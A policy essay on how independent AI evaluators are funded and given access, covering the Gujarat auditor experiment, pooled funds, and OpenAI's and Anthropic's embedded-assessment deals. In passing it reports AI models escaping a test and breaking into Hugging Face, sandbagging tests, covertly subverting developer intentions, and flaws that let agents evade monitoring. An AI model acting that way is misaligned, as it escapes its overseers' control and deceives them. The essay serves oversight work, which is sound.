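The best evidence on changing who pays comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had some sensible protections. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

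Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants in the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
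- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

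Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran secret back-checks on plants in the old system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked both compliant and plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of 23 percentage points.

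Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and still found more truthful reports under the new system. The same firms changed their behaviour according to who had hired them and who was checking, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the new system had cut it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest had cut it most. The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

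### Which reform made the difference

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so we can't tell how much each part, such as random assignment of auditors or central payment, contributed to the drop in false reports. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay helped separately in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

Higher pay alone seems an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would usually still have earned more by inventing the readings. The back-checks gave auditors a reason to take real readings, and higher pay meant they had more to lose if the regulator disqualified them.

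The parts of the reform also probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business, despite some checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, and without checks a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. A network that adopted only the central payment would be using a reform that nobody has tested by itself.

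### What may not carry over to AI

A back-check in Gujarat measured the same chemical at the same place with the same method, so it gave a fairly good idea of the truth. Most questions in AI evaluation have no comparable check. If the network paid members according to how closely they agreed with a second evaluator, it would penalize any member that found something the second evaluator had missed, and so reduce the variety that a pluralist network exists to protect. The network could safely link pay to accuracy only where it knows the right answer, as with planted flaws.

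Random assignment is also harder in AI because there are fewer organisations. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the study, 42 audit firms, while AI has a handful of leading developers and a few dozen evaluators. Some jobs may have only one qualified evaluator, so they couldn't be assigned at random.

The misconduct in Gujarat was also unusually crude, because auditors were reporting numbers they hadn't measured. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could choose an easy test or describe a worrying result in mild terms, and repeating the test would not reveal either.

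The law also required plants to accept an audit, and the regulator could act on the results. If a developer can refuse to take part, honest reports may lead it to stop cooperating instead of fixing its model. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

Finally, the researchers raised the money for the study rather than collecting it from the plants in the new system. The results support separating evaluators' pay from the evaluated company's wishes, but they don't show whether companies would pay a levy or whether the body collecting it would stay independent of those companies.

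### Four sources of money

An AI evaluator could get its money from the developer, a grant, a public budget or a pooled fund that developers have to pay into.

| Source | Who picks the evaluator | Who can stop the money | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Can start at once | Rewards leniency |
| Grant | Donor | Donor | The evaluator can refuse company money | The same few donors support much of the field |
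| Public budget | Government | Legislature or ministers | Can come with legal powers | Priorities change with the government |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Fund's administrator | Legislature, by changing the law | Developers pay without choosing | Needs a law and a trustworthy administrator |

Grants can grow quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, according to CNBC. Such growth depends on donors' attention, which may later shift to something else. Grants also mean that charities pay to examine products that other people profit from.

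Public funding avoids that problem, but taxpayers bear the cost. It can also make hiring difficult. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps as one reason to keep the body that recognises evaluators outside government, and the same caps would make it harder for a public evaluator to compete with developers for staff.

A good argument for making developers pay is that they create the risk and profit from the product. They also know more about the danger than anyone else, but may spend too little on understanding it because other people would suffer much of the harm. None of this entitles them to choose the evaluator. A compulsory fund charges developers without giving them that choice.

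### A compulsory fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for such a fund. It begins with a law that requires developers to pay in advance and lets the fund pursue those that don't. American drug companies have paid this kind of fee since 1992 to cover the government's review of their new medicines.

Each developer's fee would depend on how much work evaluators expect its systems to require. A company with several families of models, frequent large changes or systems that are hard to access would pay more. Fees would also rise with company size. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, and outside accountants would audit the fund every year.

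An administrator would collect the money and divide it among five accounts. The largest would pay for ordinary evaluations. A second would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. The other three would cover shared methods and help for new evaluators, public reporting, and the fund's running costs.

To get work, an evaluator would submit a plan explaining what it wants to test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject plans that lacked the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would choose among them by rotation or competition. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it would need documents to prove this and couldn't name a replacement.

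The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and submitted its final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and either follow its plan or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward or punish the evaluator for them.

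Unlike the Gujarat system, this plan has a permanent source of money and keeps some price competition. Competing for a committee's approval is much safer than competing for a polluter's, since the committee has no reason to want an empty report. Still, evaluators might gradually lower their bids until they could no longer afford the slow, exploratory work that finds unfamiliar problems. A fixed price based on estimated cost, as in Gujarat, would avoid this, though the fund would sometimes overpay for an easy job.

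To save money, Kalkar and colleagues would place the administrator inside the body that recognises evaluators, but govern it separately. The saving doesn't seem worth the risk, because anyone who gained control of the parent body could threaten both an evaluator's official status and its income.

### Assigning work in a pluralist network

The fund described above aims to find the right evaluator for each job, but a pluralist network would want at least two for important jobs. If three members were qualified, the network could draw two at random. The developer's favourite would take part two-thirds of the time, but always alongside a member the developer liked less. Both would publish their reports, so the developer couldn't withhold the more critical one.

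The network of nine often couldn't assign work by random draw, because only one member would be eligible for a job such as a Hindi test. Until more members joined, the network could assign the job directly and have outside native speakers review samples of the work. The reviewers would check for careless or invented results, and wouldn't have to agree with the member's conclusions.

Central assignment also threatens members' freedom to choose their own questions. None of the five accounts in Kalkar and colleagues' plan clearly pays for an evaluator to study a harm that lawmakers left out. The Brazilian trade union institute might spend all year on assigned work about cyberattacks and never get to its own questions about job applicants. A network could set aside a fixed share of the fund for questions that members choose, and let members refuse assignments without losing that share.

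Evaluators need some freedom to refuse assignments, but refusals could have the same effect as letting developers shop for lenient evaluators. If strict evaluators always declined to work with one developer because they found it too unpleasant, that developer would end up with the lenient ones. The network should publish how often members decline each developer's work, and why.

### A voluntary fund

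Since a compulsory fund needs a law, developers could start with a voluntary one. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would begin with money from the Frontier Model Forum. Each leading company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in July 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company.

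These contributions would be small for a large company but substantial for evaluators. Two contributions at the top of the range would exceed everything METR raised in its very successful six months. Linking contributions to capital spending would also make the fund grow with the industry. However, a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so the formula should count rented computing too.

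The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. It's unclear from the plan what would stop a company from leaving the fund in response to a sanction.

Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate away from a company after a set period. Rotation is reasonable protection against friendships and habits, but Gujarat's three-year limit shows that it isn't enough if the company chooses the next auditor. It would work better in their plan, because the fund would choose the next evaluator.

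Their historical model is the German system of technical inspection, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. This is an encouraging example of an industry acting before the law required it. But boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspectors, because an explosion would destroy their own building, whereas an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes.

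### Three precedents and their weaknesses

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors and is itself overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. Companies that don't pay face legal action. This is good evidence that a government can make an industry fund its own scrutiny. But the fee pays only for the overseer, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In 2013, when the PCAOB was more than ten years old, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

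The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's carmakers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Because the two sponsors often want different things from a study, neither can easily claim that the other bought the result. An AI evaluator that had to judge a sponsor's new model would come under more pressure than the institute, which does not usually have to decide whether a company may sell a particular car. The arrangement also needs both sponsors to keep paying.

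Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. It also holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end one early without the trustees' consent. These protections are strong while the money lasts, but the board relies entirely on Meta for more, and Meta has made further payments. Members who want the board to survive still have a reason to care what Meta thinks of them, especially as the next payment approaches.

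A network could combine a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's, a second source of money and separate reviewers like the Health Effects Institute's, and a trust from which a disappointed payer can't withdraw the money. But none of these three models is evidence that the combination would work for evaluators who can delay a profitable product.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much closer to the old Gujarat system, because Anthropic chose the firm and will pay it directly. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic, where they will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values.

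Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic's existing partnership, announced in December 2025, includes a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Some of the signatories may be rivals for the same work, but their argument is sound. Even if Faculty's fee were guaranteed, a damaging report could cost Accenture sales of Anthropic's products.

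Anthropic defends paying evaluators directly by citing "the importance and urgency of this work" and the lack of a settled system for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

The argument from urgency is fairly strong. A compulsory fund could take years to create, and models that need examining already exist. A large consultancy can supply staff quickly and would survive losing one client, whereas a small evaluator might not. Both companies also expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though that figure isn't the price of the evaluation.

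Urgency justifies paying an evaluator now, but it does not explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner. Anthropic could also have given the money to an outside trustee to choose the evaluator, which would have taken only weeks or months. It could still reduce the conflict of interest by paying a fixed sum in advance, giving a third party a veto over ending the contract early, and letting another evaluator repeat part of Faculty's work. The joint business would remain a problem under any of these changes.

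### METR's refusal of payment

METR, by contrast, accepted no payment from OpenAI when it helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide. Because METR does this work unpaid, a developer that dislikes its conclusions cannot respond by withholding a fee.

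METR refuses fees from developers, but they still have some influence over it because it depends on them for free products and early access. In the Opus 5.5 assessment, Anthropic could review the public summary and suggest edits, although METR approved the final text.

The policy also limits how much work METR can do. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donors have to cover the cost of every assessment. Most evaluators could not raise $71 million in commitments, and the Tanzanian language group from the earlier example has enough money for only one more year. If the network simply banned payments from developers, it would favour members that already had generous donors. It should offer members paid assignments from a pooled fund before asking them all to follow METR's example.

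## Access to AI developers and the right to publish

METR took no money from OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, but it still had a reason to consider how OpenAI would react. The two groups said they were wary of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and Reuters reported that this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Developers decide which evaluators to let in, what they see and how long they stay, and can often influence what they publish.

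### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with an ordinary account can find out how a released model behaves with users. That is enough access to answer many of the questions in the invented network of nine, such as whether a model misleads German customers or gives safe health advice in Hindi. Evaluators need more access to support claims about a model's hidden abilities, its training or its developer's conduct.

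| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released model treats users | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Unreleased model, with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | What the model is able to do | How the company uses and controls it |
| Test methods, results and safety documents | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence | Whether the documents match what happens in practice |
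| Training data, code and saved versions of the model | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Whether anyone acted on warning signs |
| Monitoring systems, permissions and activity logs | Whether safeguards work inside the company | Activity that nobody recorded |
| Private conversations with staff | Where the written record is wrong or incomplete | Whether an employee's account is accurate |

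Most outside evaluators of frontier models have only tested them remotely, usually before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators models that answer any request, however harmful, and letting others read a model's step-by-step reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

Reviewing documents can help when a test is too expensive to repeat. Before releasing its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI improved the test in response to their comments, but the reviewers still depended on the company to run it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar limit on reviews of safety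 arguments, since documents describe how a system should work, not necessarily how it does.

Testing a finished model can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Apollo benefits from this argument because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the argument.

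An evaluator can learn something about a company without working inside it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR could test the models itself, but it relied on what the companies chose to tell it for much of its other information.

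An embedded evaluator can check more of those statements. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One assessment is a small sample, but this was a good result for so little staff time.

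### How a developer can influence an unpaid evaluator

A developer can choose the evaluator, approve the individual researchers and decide which of its employees they meet. If 5 of a developer's 100 engineers know about a serious problem, an evaluator that interviews 20 engineers at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the developer picks the 20, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the evaluator can't know what it is.

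The company may choose interviewees in good faith, but a manager who has to approve 20 people will naturally pick those who know the subject well and are careful about secrets. That probably leaves out the unhappy engineer who thinks a safeguard doesn't work.

Narrowing the scope can have the same effect. If an evaluation covers one model over one month, the company doesn't have to hide anything that happened to another model or in another month. An evaluator on a short visit has to look for the most obvious problems and rely on the company's summaries for the rest. A company can also remove the evidence for a report's conclusion without changing the conclusion, so that a well-supported finding looks like an opinion.

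### The Hugging Face investigation

Several of these problems arose when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI planned to have the researchers on site for two days, but the investigation took six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have written their report from a less complete record.

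They also couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers also acknowledged the agents' poor judgement in their own report.

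OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

METR and Redwood's conclusions may well be right, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if they hadn't been thinking about the next incident. OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone to have this effect, so a rule against threats wouldn't have prevented it. METR and Redwood at least disclosed the pressure, which another evaluator might not have done.

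The two groups accepted stricter publication terms for a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

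### From promises to negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

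Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord, signed at the end of the month, provided for outside assessment but didn't settle any of these terms.

Both companies offered less in private talks than they promised in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two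 sides got to know each other.

Anthropic has some reason to be careful with an organisation that has never handled its secrets, but a right to approve the whole report goes well beyond protecting them. It would apply to the evaluators least able to resist, and it would discourage new members of a pluralist network from disagreeing with established ones. When Anthropic named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it said the details of access and reporting weren't final.

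OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms were better than those of the summer test, when METR and Redwood couldn't disclose whether there had been major redactions.

METR also published a proposal in October for assessing whether an unreleased model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends. METR said that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

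### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors under the new programme. Apollo and Transluce have agreed to fairly detailed terms.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Main question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would anyone notice? | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? |
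| Material | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff contact | Employees approved by OpenAI | Researchers who can explain the tests |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

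Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can tell readers how that affects its conclusions. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

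The terms are stricter for conversations. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also means the company learns what its employees have said whenever Apollo asks for confirmation.

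Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises that the non-profit will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

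The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in an internal model, the full finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce couldn't publish it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's October proposal. It has also agreed in principle to another METR assessment of its monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope.

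Goodfire sells tools for studying the internal workings of AI models. It has agreed to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire's researchers will publish some of what they learn. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire before the agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's work could make models safer, but it seems closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation.

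### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

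Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company could do well in all four assessments while ignoring a promise about when to pause training.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, concentrating on the most important safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements go further than the Accord, which doesn't require any publication, but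 Altman promised more than it requires.

The companies have secrets to protect, and people in the talks told Reuters that developers feared evaluators would take information to rivals. An evaluator working on site will also come across secrets unrelated to the evaluation. These worries justify background checks, company devices and limits on copying. They are a weaker reason for a company to decide which employees an evaluator may meet, since the evaluator has already agreed to keep secrets.

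The agreements improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts. The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research, treated any work based on an unreleased model as confidential, and kept even the contract's terms secret. An evaluator bound by all of those terms couldn't have told readers what restrictions it had accepted. Apollo and Transluce can disclose their restrictions, which makes their reports easier to judge even where the access is poor.

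Limits on access still restrict what the reports can establish. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose Apollo checks a random sample of 10,000 sessions and finds no attempts. It could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been up to about 300 attempts. This assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw, and the result would apply only to the models and periods that OpenAI had agreed to include.

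### The dismissed researchers

Helping outside evaluators can be risky for a developer's staff. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three have publicly criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

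Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the agreements. Mowshowitz doesn't take a position on whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to make other employees more cautious, which seems likely either way. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration will probably say less to the next evaluator.

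OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Evaluators such as METR are not government agencies, so access agreements should state that an employee who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith, within the agreed security rules, has not broken confidentiality. OpenAI could still discipline someone who sent its training code to a rival.

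### Minimum terms for a network

OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of its four evaluators. A developer dealing separately with the nine members of the invented network could do the same and give the most access to whichever member accepted the weakest publication rights. The members could prevent this by agreeing on minimum terms in advance.

The minimum terms should give every member the right to state its conclusions in its own words, describe the conditions it worked under, and report what the developer refused or removed. None of these rights requires a developer to reveal how it trains a model. The amount of access could vary, because a consumer organisation doesn't need training code and a developer may have good reasons to start with limited access.

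Even this minimum would have ruled out METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, since they couldn't disclose the redactions. That would have been a loss, because the test found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. The network could let members accept such work privately, provided they didn't present the result as a network evaluation.

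Charnock, Williams and their colleagues propose a sensible default in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Evaluators would receive whatever they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They also want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous access would have helped in the Hugging Face case, because the evaluators would already have known the systems and had the right to see the transcripts.

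Access for a fixed term would also reduce the pressure that METR and Redwood described. If a developer had agreed to two years of access, a harsh report in the first three months wouldn't put the next visit at risk. The pressure would return as the two years ran out. The network could reduce it further by choosing the next member itself and passing on every question the previous member hadn't been able to answer, so that a developer that got rid of a critic would face the same questions from someone else.

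A public list of refused requests would show which questions developers kept evaluators from investigating. It would be more useful than an approval rate, because a developer could grant 48 of 50 requests and advertise a 96% rate even if the two it refused were for the safety team's messages and the training code. Each entry should give the kind of material requested, the date and the developer's reason, and should be published after a delay if it would reveal an unreleased product. The list would not include requests that evaluators were too cautious to make.

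### Shared rooms and scarce staff

When several members need to see the same confidential material, the developer could provide a secure room with its own computers instead of sending each member a copy. Members would take turns using the room and couldn't take data away. OpenAI's summer test used locked-down devices on the company's premises. The network should supply the room's supervisor, because few employees will criticise their employer in front of a colleague.

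A shared room would help small members most. The Tanzanian language group has no secure office, but it could examine Kiswahili transcripts there that a developer would never send to Dar es Salaam. Travel would be expensive, so the network might eventually need a second room in Africa or Asia.

A shared room could leave all the evaluators with the same incomplete evidence. If OpenAI had put its first set of Hugging Face transcripts in one, nine evaluators could have missed the same events. Each member should therefore be able to draw its own sample from the original records, and should write down its first findings before discussing them with the others.

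Developers also want to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. This restriction is reasonable for individuals but damaging if it covers whole organisations, because the British security institute in the network of nine would have to choose one developer and ignore the rest. An organisation's separate teams could work at separate developers, as long as they didn't share each company's secrets with one another.

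Cooling-off periods would use up scarce staff even faster. Suppose the network had 12 people cleared to handle secrets about weapons, and each spent four months inside one developer followed by six months away from all developers. Each person would be available 40% of the time, so on average fewer than five would be at work. With six developers to examine, there would be less than one person per developer, and no evaluator could check another's work.

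Without the cooling-off period, there would be two cleared evaluators for each developer. The network could require a break only when someone moves to a rival, and let people return to the same developer without one. Returning evaluators might become too friendly with the developer's staff, so the network should pair each of them with a newcomer. It should also reserve cleared evaluators for work that requires clearance. Someone studying whether managers ignored a safety warning needs to protect trade secrets, but doesn't usually need classified information about weapons.

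### Who decides what to remove

Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of management, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. A network would need someone outside the developer to decide these disputes, such as a panel with a retired judge, a security engineer and an expert on the relevant danger.

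The panel would see the disputed passage in full. If the developer claimed that the passage revealed a trade secret, it would have to show what harm publication would do, and the passage would be published if the developer missed a deadline of perhaps ten days. If the dispute was over instructions that could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack, the passage would be withheld until the panel had ruled, because delay is usually less harmful than publishing dangerous instructions by mistake.

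Evaluators can usually publish a finding without revealing a developer's secrets. They could report, without describing the training method, that training had rewarded a model for hiding its errors. But sometimes the finding itself is commercially valuable. METR's November report, described by NPR, covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, which matters for public safety but would also interest any competitor. In such cases, the panel could replace an exact figure with a range, but it shouldn't suppress the conclusion.

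A further rule should cover the publication of dangerous details about flaws that the developer can fix. The evaluator could immediately announce that it had found a serious weakness, give the developer the technical details, and publish them after a fixed period or once the repair worked. If a weakness in the monitoring system would let agents hide their actions, even an announcement might help someone exploit it, so the panel could allow a short delay before the announcement too. The evaluator itself should check the repair. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary.

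A developer has no obvious reason to let outsiders overrule it, and a voluntary panel could lose its authority the first time a company ignored a ruling. A law could make the rulings binding. Until one does, an evaluator's only remedy would be to report that the developer had ignored the panel, so evaluators have another reason to insist on the right to describe their working conditions.

### Research without an invitation

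Even good access rules don't help researchers whom no developer has invited. Their work is a useful check on network members with access, since a developer can't choose these researchers or limit their questions. However, many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that reveals flaws, and a developer that detects it can suspend the researcher's account.

In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal by Shayne Longpre and seven co-authors for two voluntary commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Such a lawsuit in the United States might rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or on the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts breaking technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would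 promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who followed the rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that existing protections for researchers mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out research on bias or harmful answers. Some companies also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its protection to academic research on model safety, so public pressure has had some effect.

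Companies can't easily tell researchers from criminals because both may type the same request, such as how to make a nerve agent. The proposal would let companies enforce their rules as usual against people who break the law or ignore reporting procedures, and would use independent reviewers to help decide who qualifies. A network could provide those reviewers. It could also give registered researchers accounts that identify them to the secretariat but not to the developer, which would stop a company from treating an evaluator better than its other customers.

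Anonymous accounts would be too risky for tests on the most dangerous subjects, because someone who stole one could get answers that the company refuses to everyone else. Those tests should stay in secure rooms with vetted staff. For all other tests, the protection shouldn't depend on belonging to the network, because critics of the network would then need its permission to work. Legislation would be more reliable than a company's promise, which can be withdrawn after an embarrassing result.

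## Publishing disagreements and acting on them

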